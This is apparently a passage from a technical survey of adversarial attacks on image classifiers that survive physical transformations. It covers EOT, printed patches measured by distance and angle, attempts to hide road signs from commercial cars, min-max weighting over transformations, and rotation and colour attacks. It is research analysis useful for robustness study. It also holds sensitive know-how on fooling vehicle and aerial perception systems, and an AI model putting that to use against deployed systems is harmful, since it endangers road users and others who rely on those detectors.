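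The classifier was right on 70% of the transformed original images but only 0.9% of the transformed adversarial ones, so the attack added about 69 percentage points of error. The attack must therefore have caused errors in at least 98.7% of the cases the classifier would otherwise have got right. The corresponding figure for the simulated objects is 98.4%. The results for the printed objects need no adjustment for existing errors, because the classifier recognised the unperturbed prints every time.

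The physical evidence comes from only two objects. The team chose viewpoints by walking around them, so the photographs aren't a random sample. Even if they were, two correct classifications in 100 photographs would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The turtle is also stronger evidence about angle than about distance, because the poses sampled during the attack covered every rotation, while the simulated camera's distance varied only from 2.5 to 3 units.

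### When the simulation differs from reality

EOT gives no guarantee about transformations outside the distribution the attacker sampled. In the two-feature example, suppose the attacker thinks the swap happens 1% of the time and keeps the FGSM perturbation. The attacker expects a 99% success rate, but if the swap happens half the time, the actual rate is 50%. In general, the two rates can differ by as much as the total probability the attacker assigned to the wrong transformations, which is 49 percentage points here.

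One precaution is to sample a wider range of transformations than seems necessary. Athalye and colleagues did this to handle printing errors, using only a crude model of the printer's colours. A wider range requires a larger perturbation, and they predicted that a more accurate printer, or a better model of its colours, would have allowed a smaller one. If the range is too wide, no perturbation can work, as in their example of a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value.

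Distance is a common source of mismatch because a faraway camera merges fine details. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, worked out the effect for a decal on the roof of a vehicle seen from almost directly above. Their decal had 256 points along each two-metre side, and each camera pixel covered 5.6 centimetres. The number of points per pixel along one side is therefore

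256 × 0.056 / 2.0 ≈ 7.2.

The camera averages away any pattern much finer than that. Shrestha and colleagues therefore blurred the decal during the attack, so that the optimiser couldn't rely on details the camera wouldn't record. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) addressed the same problem by grouping a patch's pixels into larger areas of uniform colour, and reported that the improvement in simulation carried over to physical tests.

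An attack's success can also depend on the camera. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) describes attacks designed for one camera's image processing or optics. They reached their target label more than 90% of the time, but had no such effect through cameras with different processing or optics, even when the classifier was the same. An attacker who doesn't know the camera therefore has to include several kinds of camera in the sampled distribution or risk failure.

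### Printed patches by distance and angle

In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) report the most informative recent physical test, which used adversarial patches. These cover a small area with an arbitrary pattern instead of changing the whole image slightly. Yuan and Zhang optimised each patch from a single photograph of an object, using EOT and a target label, then printed it and attached it to the object. The seven objects were three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They took about 305 photographs per scene from different positions and estimated the camera's position for each.

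This let them compare the success of the printed patch with two predictions for the same camera positions. One prediction used the usual shortcut of warping a flat image of the patch and pasting it onto a picture of the scene. The other built the patch into a 3D reconstruction of the scene made from ordinary photographs. The table shows how often the classifier returned the target label.

| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | Flat overlay | 3D reconstruction |
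|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
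| All | All | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

The overlay was least accurate at close range and steep angles, where it predicted a success rate of about 60% but the printed patch almost never worked. Yuan and Zhang explain that the overlay shows the patch as if it faced the camera, while a real one would look narrow and distorted. EOT may have the same problem, since attackers often use the same kind of flat warping to generate their sampled views.

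The overlay's predictions were too high in some rows and too low in others, so most of this error cancels out in the overall rates. The 3D reconstruction was also more accurate overall than row by row. It predicted a rate of 42% at nearly head-on angles beyond three metres, where the real rate was 25%.

At angles over 45 degrees, the printed patch almost never worked within one metre but had its highest success rate between one and three metres. This result is hard to interpret because each row pools photographs of different objects, and the two rows may contain different mixtures of them. The table is therefore better evidence of how well each simulation predicts reality than of the effect of angle alone.

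Yuan and Zhang then used reconstructed scenes to test how wide the sampled range should be. Patches made without EOT worked almost exclusively near the original view. Rotations of up to 5 degrees and rescaling of up to 5% helped a little, while rotations of up to 20 degrees and rescaling by a factor of 0.7 to 1.25 helped a great deal. Widening these ranges to 30 degrees and 0.6 to 1.4 brought no consistent improvement. Most of the benefit came from the geometric changes. Patches optimised only for blur, noise and compression failed at almost every distance and angle.

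These comparisons used targeted attacks. In separate tests on 59 reconstructed scenes, non-targeted attacks worked over a wider range of views. After Yuan and Zhang subtracted the errors the classifiers made on the same views without a patch, the remaining effect still shrank as the camera moved away from the original position.

A larger attack budget can mean a larger patch or larger changes to each pixel. Enlarging their patches generally raised the success rate, while penalising the size of the pixel changes barely reduced the range of views in which a patch worked. Patch area may therefore matter more than the size of the pixel changes for an attacker who can print any pattern. Even the largest patches failed at unfavourable distances and angles.

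### Lighting, printing and other cameras

Yuan and Zhang didn't test changes in lighting or the processing inside different cameras. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) covers lighting, with 30 types of printed patch, five light levels, distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, and angles from −90 to 90 degrees. The attacks became less effective as the light increased. But its 540 frames average only 18 per type of patch, barely more than the 15 combinations of light and distance. That is enough to show a general trend but not to separate the effects of light, distance and angle for a given patch.

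Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, measured more directly how much printing weakens a patch. They made non-targeted patches for five objects and compared digital and printed versions on two object detectors. The detectors' average confidence in the objects was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with a digital patch and 0.90 with a printed one. The printed patches lowered confidence less than a quarter as much as the digital ones, even though the team used an industrial printer and the same camera for designing and testing the patches.

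Biton and colleagues also found that 99.34% of a patch's pixels differed between the digital and printed versions, averaged over three cameras. This figure overstates the effect of printing, because two photographs of the same unchanged scene, taken 30 seconds apart, differed in 78.26% of their pixels. The largest difference at any pixel shows the effect of printing more clearly, averaging 221 on the 0 to 255 scale after printing and about 75 between successive photographs. Biton and colleagues used the three cameras only to compare pixels, so the experiment doesn't show whether a patch designed for one camera would work on another.

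Shrestha and colleagues tried to account for printing when optimising their attack. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, then restricted the optimiser to colours the printer could reproduce. Their attack, a non-targeted form of EOT, lowered the probability of the true label, "vehicle", averaged over different frames and simulated printing errors. In simulation, the colour restriction strengthened the attack against some models and weakened it against others.

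They compared every rate with that of a control decal of the same size, because covering part of a vehicle can hide it from a detector whatever the pattern. They attribute most of the raw success against detectors to the mere presence of an object on the roof. Their physical test detected no effect from the printed decal, but the upper bound on the success rate was 13.3%, slightly above the 12.1% predicted by the simulation. The result is therefore consistent with both a failed attack and one that worked as predicted.

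*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) tested printed patches on cars filmed from the air. The patches lowered the detector's confidence, but the arrangement that worked best in simulation was generally not the best one outdoors.

### From single frames to a passing car

A high average over photographs may still be too low to fool a car, whose camera captures the same sign many times as it approaches. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks meant to hide signs from four commercial vehicle models. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack, surrogate model and vehicle. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The researchers had no access to the cars' sign-recognition models,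 which accounts for some of the difference, but in a few cases an attack worked every time.

They also found that commercial systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. To hide the sign, an attack therefore has to succeed every time the system could detect it. If an attack works in 90% of frames and there are 20 independent chances to detect the sign, the probability of hiding it throughout is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Neighbouring frames are similar, so failures tend to cluster and the true figure may be higher. But when Wang and colleagues recalculated the success of existing attacks with this memory included, some that had scored roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even with full access to the model. The memory helps attacks that make the system detect a sign that isn't there, because a single successful frame can be enough.

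## Flips, crops and brightness on CIFAR-10: raising the lowest loss

When an attacker averages the loss over transformations, as in EOT, a large increase in loss under one transformation can make up for a failure under another. This is a problem for an attacker who has to succeed every time, for example to hide a sign from a car that stores the signs it has detected.

### How an average can hide a failure

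Suppose an image may reach the classifier either flipped or cropped, and the margin is 2 in both cases. The attacker has two patterns to add to the image. At full strength, the first pattern lowers the margin of the flipped image by 5 and has no effect on the cropped one. The second lowers the margin by 1 for the flipped image and by 3 for the cropped one. The budget doesn't allow both at full strength, so the attacker spends a share s of it on the first pattern and the rest on the second. If the effects simply add up, the margins are

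flipped: 2 − 5s − (1 − s) = 1 − 4s

cropped: 2 − 3(1 − s) = −1 + 3s

| Share s | Margin, flipped | Margin, cropped | Average margin | Higher margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2/7 | −1/7 | −1/7 | −1/7 | −1/7 |
| 1 | −3 | 2 | −1/2 | 2 |

The average margin is −s/2, so an attacker who minimises it puts the whole budget into the first pattern. The classifier then gets the flipped image badly wrong but still recognises the cropped one, with the same margin of 2 as before the attack. Maximising average cross-entropy leads to the same choice. With two labels, the average is 1.59 at s = 1 and only 0.77 at s = 2/7.

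The attack works on both images only if s is between 1/4 and 1/3. To find this range, the attacker can use the worst-case objective:

maximise over δ the smallest of L(t₁(x + δ), y), …, L(t_K(x + δ), y), subject to |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel j.

Here t₁ to t_K are the K transformations the attacker wants the attack to survive. If the loss is the negative of the margin, maximizing the lowest loss means minimizing the highest margin. In the example, the best choice is s = 2/7, where the two margins are equal.

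### Giving each transformation a weight

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization*, solve this problem by giving each transformation a weight. Write Lᵢ(δ) for the loss under transformation i and wᵢ for its weight. The weights can't be negative and must sum to one. The problem becomes

maximise over δ, and minimise over w, the sum Σ wᵢLᵢ(δ).

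For any given perturbation, the weighted sum is smallest when all the weight is on the transformation with the lowest loss, so this is still the worst-case objective. Wang and colleagues use the opposite sign, with a loss that falls as the attack succeeds, so they minimise over the perturbation and maximise over the weights.

Putting all the weight on one transformation can make the search unstable. In the example, suppose the attacker starts at s = 0.2 and changes s by 0.1 at each step. The flipped image has the higher margin, 0.2, so the attacker moves to s = 0.3. There the cropped image has the higher margin, −0.1, so the attacker moves back. The search keeps alternating between s = 0.2, where the attack fails, and s = 0.3, where it works.

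To prevent this, Wang and colleagues add a penalty for unequal weights:

maximise over δ, and minimise over w, the sum Σ wᵢLᵢ(δ) + (γ/2) Σ (wᵢ − 1/K)².

With γ = 0, this is the pure worst case. As γ grows, the weights approach 1/K each and the attack turns into EOT.

In the example, the solution is s = 2/7 + γ/49, up to a maximum of 1. The attack works on both images only if γ is below 7/3, and it is the same as averaging when γ is 35 or more. These limits depend on the scale of the loss, so a value of γ that suits one network may be too large for another. If every margin were ten times larger, the attack would work on both images for any γ up to about 23.

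### One step on the perturbation, one on the weights

The algorithm alternates between the perturbation and the weights:

1. Start with a perturbation and a set of weights, for instance equal ones.
2. Holding the weights fixed, take one PGD step that raises the weighted loss, and return the perturbation to the budget.
3. Holding the perturbation fixed, compute the loss under every transformation. Change each weight by −β[Lᵢ + γ(wᵢ − 1/K)], where β is the step size.
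4. Project the weights back onto the allowed set, known as the probability simplex. This means subtracting the same number from every weight and replacing negative results with zero, with the number chosen so that the weights sum to one.
5. Repeat from the second step.

Suppose the attacker in the example has reached s = 1 with equal weights. The losses are 3 for the flipped image and −2 for the cropped one. With β = 0.1, the weights change from 0.5 each to 0.2 and 0.7. These sum to 0.9, so the projection adds 0.05 to each, giving 0.25 and 0.75. The weighted margin now rises by 1.25 for each unit of s, so the next step lowers s. With β = 0.3, the weights would become −0.4 and 1.1, and the projection would turn them into 0 and 1.

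Wang and colleagues recommend setting β to one divided by the number of attack steps, and found that values of γ from 0 to 10 performed reasonably well. They also use the final weights to judge which cases are hardest to attack. When they attacked four handwritten-digit classifiers at once, the order of the weights matched the order of the classifiers' accuracy under attack. But a weight doesn't directly measure how high a margin is. In the example, the pure worst-case solution has equal margins but weights of 3/7 for the flipped image and 4/7 for the cropped one, because the cropped image's margin responds more slowly to s.

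Wang and colleagues prove that after T steps the algorithm approaches a stationary point at a rate proportional to 1/T. At such a point, small changes to the perturbation or the weights bring no further improvement to a first approximation. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The gradient of each loss changes at no more than a fixed rate, L, as the perturbation changes.
- The allowed perturbations form a closed, bounded and convex set.
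- The step size is at most 1/L for the perturbation and below 1/γ for the weights.

Many networks violate the first assumption because they contain units whose slope jumps at zero. The second assumption holds for a budget on the largest change to any pixel, but not for a limit on the number of changed pixels. The proof also relies on the penalty, so it doesn't cover the worst case without it. Even where the theorem applies, a stationary point isn't necessarily the best perturbation. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) lists the transformation attack among its examples and extends its own convergence guarantees to weights of this kind and to budgets on Euclidean length.

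### Six views of each image

Wang and colleagues tested the method with non-targeted attacks on four CIFAR-10 classifiers. The attacks ran for 20 steps and could change each pixel by at most 0.03, or just under 8 on a 255-point scale. Each image had six views: the original, a horizontal flip, a vertical flip, a brightness change, a gamma correction (which mainly changes the mid-tones) and a crop. An attack counted as a success only if the same perturbation fooled the classifier in all six views.

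An earlier version of the paper, *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), also gives the success rate averaged over the views. In the table, EOT means equal weights.

| Classifier | All six views, EOT | All six views, adjusted weights | Average view, EOT | Average view, adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55.88% | 60.03% | 85.05% | 85.65% |
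| B | 72.21% | 77.43% | 91.06% | 91.78% |
| C | 56.51% | 63.58% | 87.26% | 88.63% |
| D | 61.13% | 67.49% | 87.65% | 88.97% |

The team reports an improvement of 9.39%, but this is a relative gain. The success rate on all six views rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points.

Most of the improvement came from the views that were hardest to attack. Classifier C's accuracy fell from 21.9% to 14.8% on horizontally flipped images and from 15.4% to 13.4% on cropped images. Its accuracy on the original images rose slightly, from 7.7% to 8.5%. The attack also became slightly weaker against the other three classifiers on the original, brightness and gamma views.

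Adjusting the weights also improved the average success rate, which EOT optimizes only indirectly, through the average loss. The loss in this test kept rising as margins fell, until they reached −50, so an attack with equal weights could use much of its budget on views that already fooled the classifier.

The hardest view also varied from image to image. Under EOT, classifier A's accuracy was below 22% on every view, yet it recognised at least one view of 44% of the images. The same fixed weights can't suit all of these images. Wang and colleagues tested fixed weights in their attack on four classifiers at once, counting an attack as successful only if it fooled all four. They also tested a simpler remedy, capping the loss so that the attack gains nothing from lowering a margin beyond some point.

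| Weights on the four classifiers | Success, MNIST | Success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 48.2% | 73.3% |
| Equal, with a capped loss | 71.5% | 77.8% |
| Fixed at the average final weights | 77.8% | 81.0% |
| Adjusted at every step | 90.2% | 84.4% |

The gain on MNIST was much larger than in the test with six views, probably because the four classifiers differed more in how hard they were to fool. With equal weights, two of them still had accuracies of 41% and 35%, while the attack fooled the other two almost every time.

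Adjusting the weights made the attack take 1.31 times as long, so an EOT attack could run about 26 steps instead of 20 in the same time. The success rates include errors the classifiers would have made without an attack, which may be common for upside-down pictures. These errors affect both methods, so they don't explain the difference between them.

The test also didn't cover sequences of transformations, since each view had at most one. The attacker could treat a whole sequence as a single transformation, but the list would soon grow very long. Five operations, each used at most once and in any order, make 325 sequences, and the attack must compute the loss for each of them at every step. Wang and colleagues shorten the list by allowing each entry to be a category, such as all rotations, with the loss averaged within it. But this average can hide a failure too, for example at the steepest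 angles.

### Searching a continuous range

Angles, scales and shifts vary continuously, so no list can include them all. The attacker can instead search for the transformation that most weakens the attack. One step changes the angle, scale or shift to lower the loss, and the next changes the perturbation to raise it again. If the software interpolates between pixels when it rotates or rescales the image, the attacker can also compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the angle and scale.

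Miao, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, used gradient steps of this kind in targeted attacks on classifiers of 3D point clouds. They found that their attacks still failed under some transformations when they used EOT. A search for the transformation most harmful to an attack can easily get stuck at a mild one, so they chose the starting points with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to decide where to look next. They also optimised each attack against a varied set of harmful transformations instead of only the worst one they had found.

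*Defense-guided Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2020) applied the worst-case idea to ImageNet photographs. The attack takes ten steps. After each step, it chooses the rotation (up to 18 degrees either way), scale (0.9 to 1.1) and diagonal shift (up to 15 pixels) that give the lowest loss. The paper doesn't specify how the attack finds this minimum. The attack averages the losses of separately rotated, rescaled and shifted copies, so it doesn't apply the transformations in sequence.

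The team measured how often non-targeted attacks built on one network fooled others. They didn't test whether the images still fooled networks after being transformed. The table gives averages over three surrogate models, excluding attacks tested on the same surrogate they were built on.

| Transformations during the attack | Success on ordinary networks | Success on adversarially trained networks |
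|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 73.2% | 29.3% |
| Random rotation, scale and shift | 83.4% | 37.9% |
| Rotation, scale and shift with the lowest loss | 85.3% | 40.4% |

Most of the improvement came from a more varied set of transformations. Choosing those with the lowest loss added only two or three percentage points and slightly lowered the success rate on the surrogate models.

### Learning the most harmful transformation

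Wu, Su and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Adversarial Transformations*, used a small neural network instead of a list of operations. It takes an image and returns an altered version, and its weights determine whether it blurs, sharpens or recolours the image. The team trains it as follows:

1. For ten steps, change the adversarial image to raise the classifier's loss both with and without the transformation network.
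2. Take one step on the transformation network so that the classifier recognises the altered adversarial image. Two extra terms in this step's objective keep the altered clean image recognisable and limit how much the network changes the adversarial image.
3. Repeat both steps ten times, then freeze the transformation network.

The final attack uses the basic iterative method to raise the sum of two losses, one for the image and one for its altered version.

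In the earlier worst-case objective, the attacker chooses a perturbation and the worst transformation follows. Wu and colleagues reverse the order by finding the transformation that best resists an attacker who can respond to it, and then attacking that one. An attack that succeeds against the most resistant transformation can still fail against the others. In the flip-and-crop example, the best response to the flip leaves a margin of −3 and the best response to the crop leaves −1, so cropping resists attack better. But the attacker's best response to the crop is s = 0, which leaves the flipped image correctly classified with a margin of 1.

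Wu and colleagues also measured transfer to other networks. With a budget of 16 out of 255, their attack beat all seven baselines in 23 of 24 combinations of surrogate and target. Attacks built on Inception v3 fooled six defences, including denoising, compression and random resizing, 78.4% of the time on average. The best baseline reached 72.1% and the basic iterative method 17.2%. The weakest result was 47.4%, against randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the image. Oddly, the same attack fooled undefended networks only about half the time, so the strength of a defence can't explain the difference between the two tests.

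The attacks' success depended heavily on the size of the filters in the transformation network. Without a transformation network, attacks built on Inception v3 had an average success rate of 22.7% on the other networks. The rate rose to 30.4% when the first layer had filters 4 pixels wide and to 37.1% at 16 pixels, but fell to 24.1% at 32 pixels. Adding another layer with 32-pixel filters didn't help. The team suggests that a network with small filters can't produce enough kinds of distortion, while an overly complex one overfits to the attack used in training.

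The team's method added only about two percentage points on average when combined with an existing attack that already used several fixed transformations. This is close to the gain Zhang and colleagues got from choosing the lowest loss. Looking for the worst transformation seems to help most when the attack would otherwise use few transformations or none. *Adaptive Image Transformations for Transfer-based Adversarial Attack* (2021) instead trains a model to select the combination of transformations that most improves transfer.

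More recent transfer attacks also use min-max objectives, but not always over transformations. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) uses varied surrogate models and searches for adversarial images that still work after small further changes. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) also applies a min-max objective to transfer.

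### Surviving a stated share of transformations

Raising the lowest loss is a poor goal when no perturbation can succeed under every transformation. In the earlier swap example with a budget of 0.8, this goal favours a perturbation that never works over the FGSM perturbation, which works whenever there is no swap.

Wang and colleagues found the same conflict when they looked for one perturbation that would fool a CIFAR-10 classifier on ten images. For one network, adjusting the weights raised the share of groups in which the perturbation worked on all ten images from 4.5% to 11.8%, but lowered the average success rate from 71.2% to 65.6%. For another network, it raised the share from 0.4% to 2.4% and lowered the average from 59.0% to 45.5%.

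An intermediate goal is for the attack to succeed under a given share of transformations, such as 80%. *GRAPHITE* (2020) describes an attack that tries to increase this share directly, and applies a minimum share when evaluating an EOT-based alternative. Like the predicted label, this share has no useful gradient, so a gradient attack still needs a smooth substitute.

*Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2024) sets such a goal for universal perturbations, which attack many images with the same pattern. The paper counts a perturbation as surviving a transformation if the transformed pattern still changes the classifier's label on more than a chosen share of images, 60% in the main results. The perturbation's score is the share of random transformations it survives.

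To estimate this score to within ψ with probability at least 1 − φ, they test n random transformations, where

n ≥ ln(2/φ) / (2ψ²).

With ψ and φ both 0.05, this gives 738. The guarantee covers a single test of a fixed perturbation. An algorithm that tests repeatedly and stops at the first good result is more likely to get one by chance.

The algorithm takes a batch of images and a sample of transformations, and estimates the score. If the score is below the required share, the algorithm takes gradient steps on the average loss until the estimate reaches that share, then moves to the next batch. The search direction therefore still comes from averaging, as in EOT, and the required share only determines how long the algorithm works on each batch.

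This test included sequences of transformations, unlike the CIFAR-10 test with six views. The table shows the scores on ImageNet against Inception v3. In the last column, the new algorithm has only as much computing time as plain averaging, which takes one gradient step per batch.

| Transformations | Ordinary universal attack | Plain averaging | New algorithm | New algorithm, equal time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
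| Rotation up to 20° | 0.0% | 69.9% | 93.2% | 72.9% |
| Shift up to 2 pixels | 35.9% | 96.1% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| Scaling, rotation, brightness and contrast | 22.3% | 85.4% | 96.1% | 86.3% |
| Rotation, shift, shear, scaling, brightness and contrast | 0.0% | 63.1% | 86.4% | 72.0% |

The longest sequence used rotations of only up to 10 degrees and small changes of every other kind, but the ordinary attack failed at every sampled setting. The new algorithm beat plain averaging by 23 percentage points on this sequence, but by only 9 when both had the same computing time. Xu and Singh report that running plain averaging for longer didn't close the gap. The 60% threshold makes the difference look larger than it is. On average over transformations, the new algorithm changed the label on 75.3% of images and plain averaging on 64.8%.

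These transformations changed only the pattern before the attacker added it to the image, as might happen to a sticker on a camera lens. When Xu and Singh transformed the whole attacked image instead, the ordinary universal attack had an average success rate of 75.6%, compared with 13.6% when only the pattern changed. The new algorithm reached 91.7%. Moving the pattern and the image together keeps them aligned, and the transformation can also cause errors by itself. The scores in the table therefore don't show how often an attack would still succeed if someone rotated the whole attacked image.

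Survival also depended on which transformations a pattern was trained on. A pattern trained on the longest sequence survived 37.3% of JPEG compression settings, and one trained on simulated fog survived 3.9%. A third, trained on random combinations of general changes to colour, shape and frequency content, survived 73.3%, although those combinations didn't include JPEG compression. But it survived only 58.3% of the rotations and other changes in the longest sequence, compared with 86.4% for the pattern trained on them.

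In the physical test, Xu and Singh transmitted perturbations by radio to a system that predicts the state of a wireless channel for a base station. The perturbations were designed to withstand timing delays and small frequency errors. They lowered the median signal-to-noise ratio of the predictions by 4.06 decibels, compared with 1.91 for an ordinary universal perturbation and 1.84 for random noise.

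## Rotations and colour shifts chosen by the attacker

In the attacks described so far, the attacker chose a perturbation but did not control the transformation that followed it. An attacker can also use the transformation itself as the attack, by searching for a rotation, translation or colour change that makes the network fail, without adding any pattern to the image.

Write θ for the settings of the transformation, such as an angle and a shift. The attacker solves

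maximise L(t_θ(x), y) over all θ in the allowed range.

An attacker who chooses the transformation looks for the one with the highest loss, whereas the worst-case objective required success under the one with the lowest. Suppose an image has a margin of 2 when upright, 0.5 when turned by 10 degrees and −0.1 when turned by 20. An attacker who controls the angle can cause a misclassification just by turning the image 20 degrees, but one whose image might arrive at any of the three angles still needs a perturbation that overcomes the margin of 2.

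The attacker's budget limits the transformation settings, such as the rotation angle or the size of the colour shift, and not the pixel values. Even a small rotation can change many pixels greatly while the picture still looks much the same.

### Gradient steps, random guesses and a grid

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, let the attacker rotate each image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to roughly 10% of its size in each direction. They compared three ways of choosing the angle and the two shifts:

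- Start from random settings and take 200 PGD steps on the three numbers.
- Try ten random settings and keep the one on which the network does worst.
- Try every point of a grid with 31 angles and five values for each shift, or 775 combinations.

The table shows the accuracy of ordinary networks under each search.

| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transformation | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
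| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten random transformations | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Ten random guesses beat 200 gradient steps on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the gradient search did about as well as a single random guess.

Combining rotations and colour shifts mattered most on MNIST. Searching a grid of shifts alone lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points, and searching a grid of angles alone lowered it by 28, but searching both together lowered it by 73. On the other two datasets, the combined drop was close to the sum of the separate drops.

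Rotating and shifting an image pushes parts of it out of the frame. To check whether this explained the errors, Engstrom and colleagues trained networks on images with a black border wide enough to keep everything in view. The grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

### Why gradient steps get stuck

When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift, they found many low peaks and, on MNIST, large flat areas as well. A gradient search stops at the nearest peak, even if the network still classifies the image correctly there.

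Suppose a network misclassifies an image only at angles between 20 and 24 degrees, and a gradient search reaches that range only if it starts between 15 and 27 degrees. If the search starts at a random angle between −30 and 30 degrees, it succeeds 20% of the time. Ten random guesses include a misclassified angle about 50% of the time, and a grid with a point every two degrees always includes one. Ten gradient searches would succeed 89% of the time, but at 200 steps each they would take 2,000 steps, while the grid tests only 31 angles.

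Gradients work well on 150,528 pixel values but badly on three settings. This may be because a search gets stuck only where no direction leads uphill, which is much less likely when there are many directions to try. With only three settings, an attacker can also try nearly every combination of their values, which is impossible with pixels.

The peaks may be only part of the explanation. A search that moves uphill from a random transformation should at least improve on its starting point, but this one did about as well as a single random guess, which suggests that it made little progress. However, Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang later also had "very limited success" with gradients in *Beyond Lp Norms*, which tested 24 transformations on ImageNet, including blur, noise and simulated weather. Choosing the worst of 50 random settings lowered accuracy from 68.4% to an average of 21.4%. They had trained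 the network without random transformations, which probably made it easier to fool.

*Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) tests attacks that vary only one setting, the roll angle of a camera on an aircraft. The gradient attack, Auto-PGD, did no better than random search. GeoRobust, a global search, was the strongest attack at every range of angles.

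GeoRobust, introduced in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023), uses only the network's scores. It treats the allowed settings as a box and measures the margin at its centre. It then cuts the box into thirds along each setting, measures the margin at the new centres, and repeats this with boxes that have a low margin at the centre or a lot of unexplored space. Under some conditions the method can also guarantee that no setting in the range fools the network.

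GeoRobust reduced an ImageNet network's accuracy from 74% to 46% using rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and scaling of up to 10%. Within the same limits, a grid also reduced accuracy to 46%, and random guesses reduced it to 49%. GeoRobust's advantage over random guessing is therefore small for a handful of settings, though it grew with more.

Wang and colleagues used GeoRobust to test 18 ImageNet networks and found that larger ones tended to resist better. The accuracy of the most robust, a large vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a series of patches), fell from 85.6% to 65.6%. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, because a smaller transformer with 88 million parameters fell to 23.4%, while an older type of network with 26 million kept 54.0%.

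### A chain of six operations

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, extended the attack to a sequence in which the attacker chooses every setting. The operations and their ranges are:

| Operation | Allowed range |
|---|---|
| Hue | Any rotation of the colour wheel |
| Saturation | 0.7 to 1.3 times the original |
| Rotation | Up to 10 degrees either way |
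| Brightness | Up to 0.2 up or down, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Contrast | 0.7 to 1.3 times the original |
| Pixel perturbation | Up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet |

The attack works through the chain one operation at a time. It takes ten PGD steps on the operation's setting, then passes the altered image to the next operation. Each setting is therefore chosen to maximise the loss at that point in the chain, without accounting for later operations.

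Hsiung and colleagues found that adjusting all the settings together, using the chain rule through the whole sequence, gave a weaker attack than adjusting them step by step, although in principle it should work better. Against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the joint search over all six operations succeeded on 91.5% of the images the network had originally classified correctly, compared with 100% for the step-by-step version. The pixel perturbation alone also reaches 100%, so the joint search missed available solutions. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that having more variables made the search harder.

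Hsiung and colleagues also compared their gradient steps with a grid over the five operations other than the pixel perturbation, using the same fixed order for both. The gradient steps worked better, the opposite of what Engstrom and colleagues had found. One reason is that a grid over five settings has to be coarse. Ten values for each setting make 100,000 combinations, while ten gradient steps per operation and five restarts need only 250 steps. The gradient search also differed from Engstrom and colleagues' in having restarts, a narrower range of angles and no shifts in position. Hsiung and colleagues didn't compare it with random guesses, so the experiment doesn't show that gradients are the best choice in five dimensions.

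### Choosing the order

Six operations have 720 possible orders. Because an order changes in jumps, it has no gradient, so Hsiung and colleagues replace it with a table of weights, with one row for each position in the chain and one column for each operation. Every row and column sums to one. The attack updates the table as follows:

1. At each position, apply every operation to the current image and blend the results, using the weights in that row.
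2. Compute the loss on the final blended image and its gradient with respect to the weights.
3. Add the gradient to the weights and take the exponential of each result. Rescale the rows and columns in turn until they sum to one again.
4. Assign each operation to one position according to the weights, and run the real chain in that order.

The attack repeats this up to five times and stops as soon as the label changes.

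Suppose there are only two operations, rotation and a pixel perturbation, and all four weights start at 0.5. If the gradient is 0.6 for the two entries that put rotation first and zero for the other two, the exponentials are e^1.1 and e^0.5. Rescaling turns them into 0.65 and 0.35, so rotation goes first.

The order chosen using the blended image may not be the best of the 720, because the blend can show things that no real order would produce. For example, a mixture of a rotated and an unrotated photograph shows two faint copies of the object.

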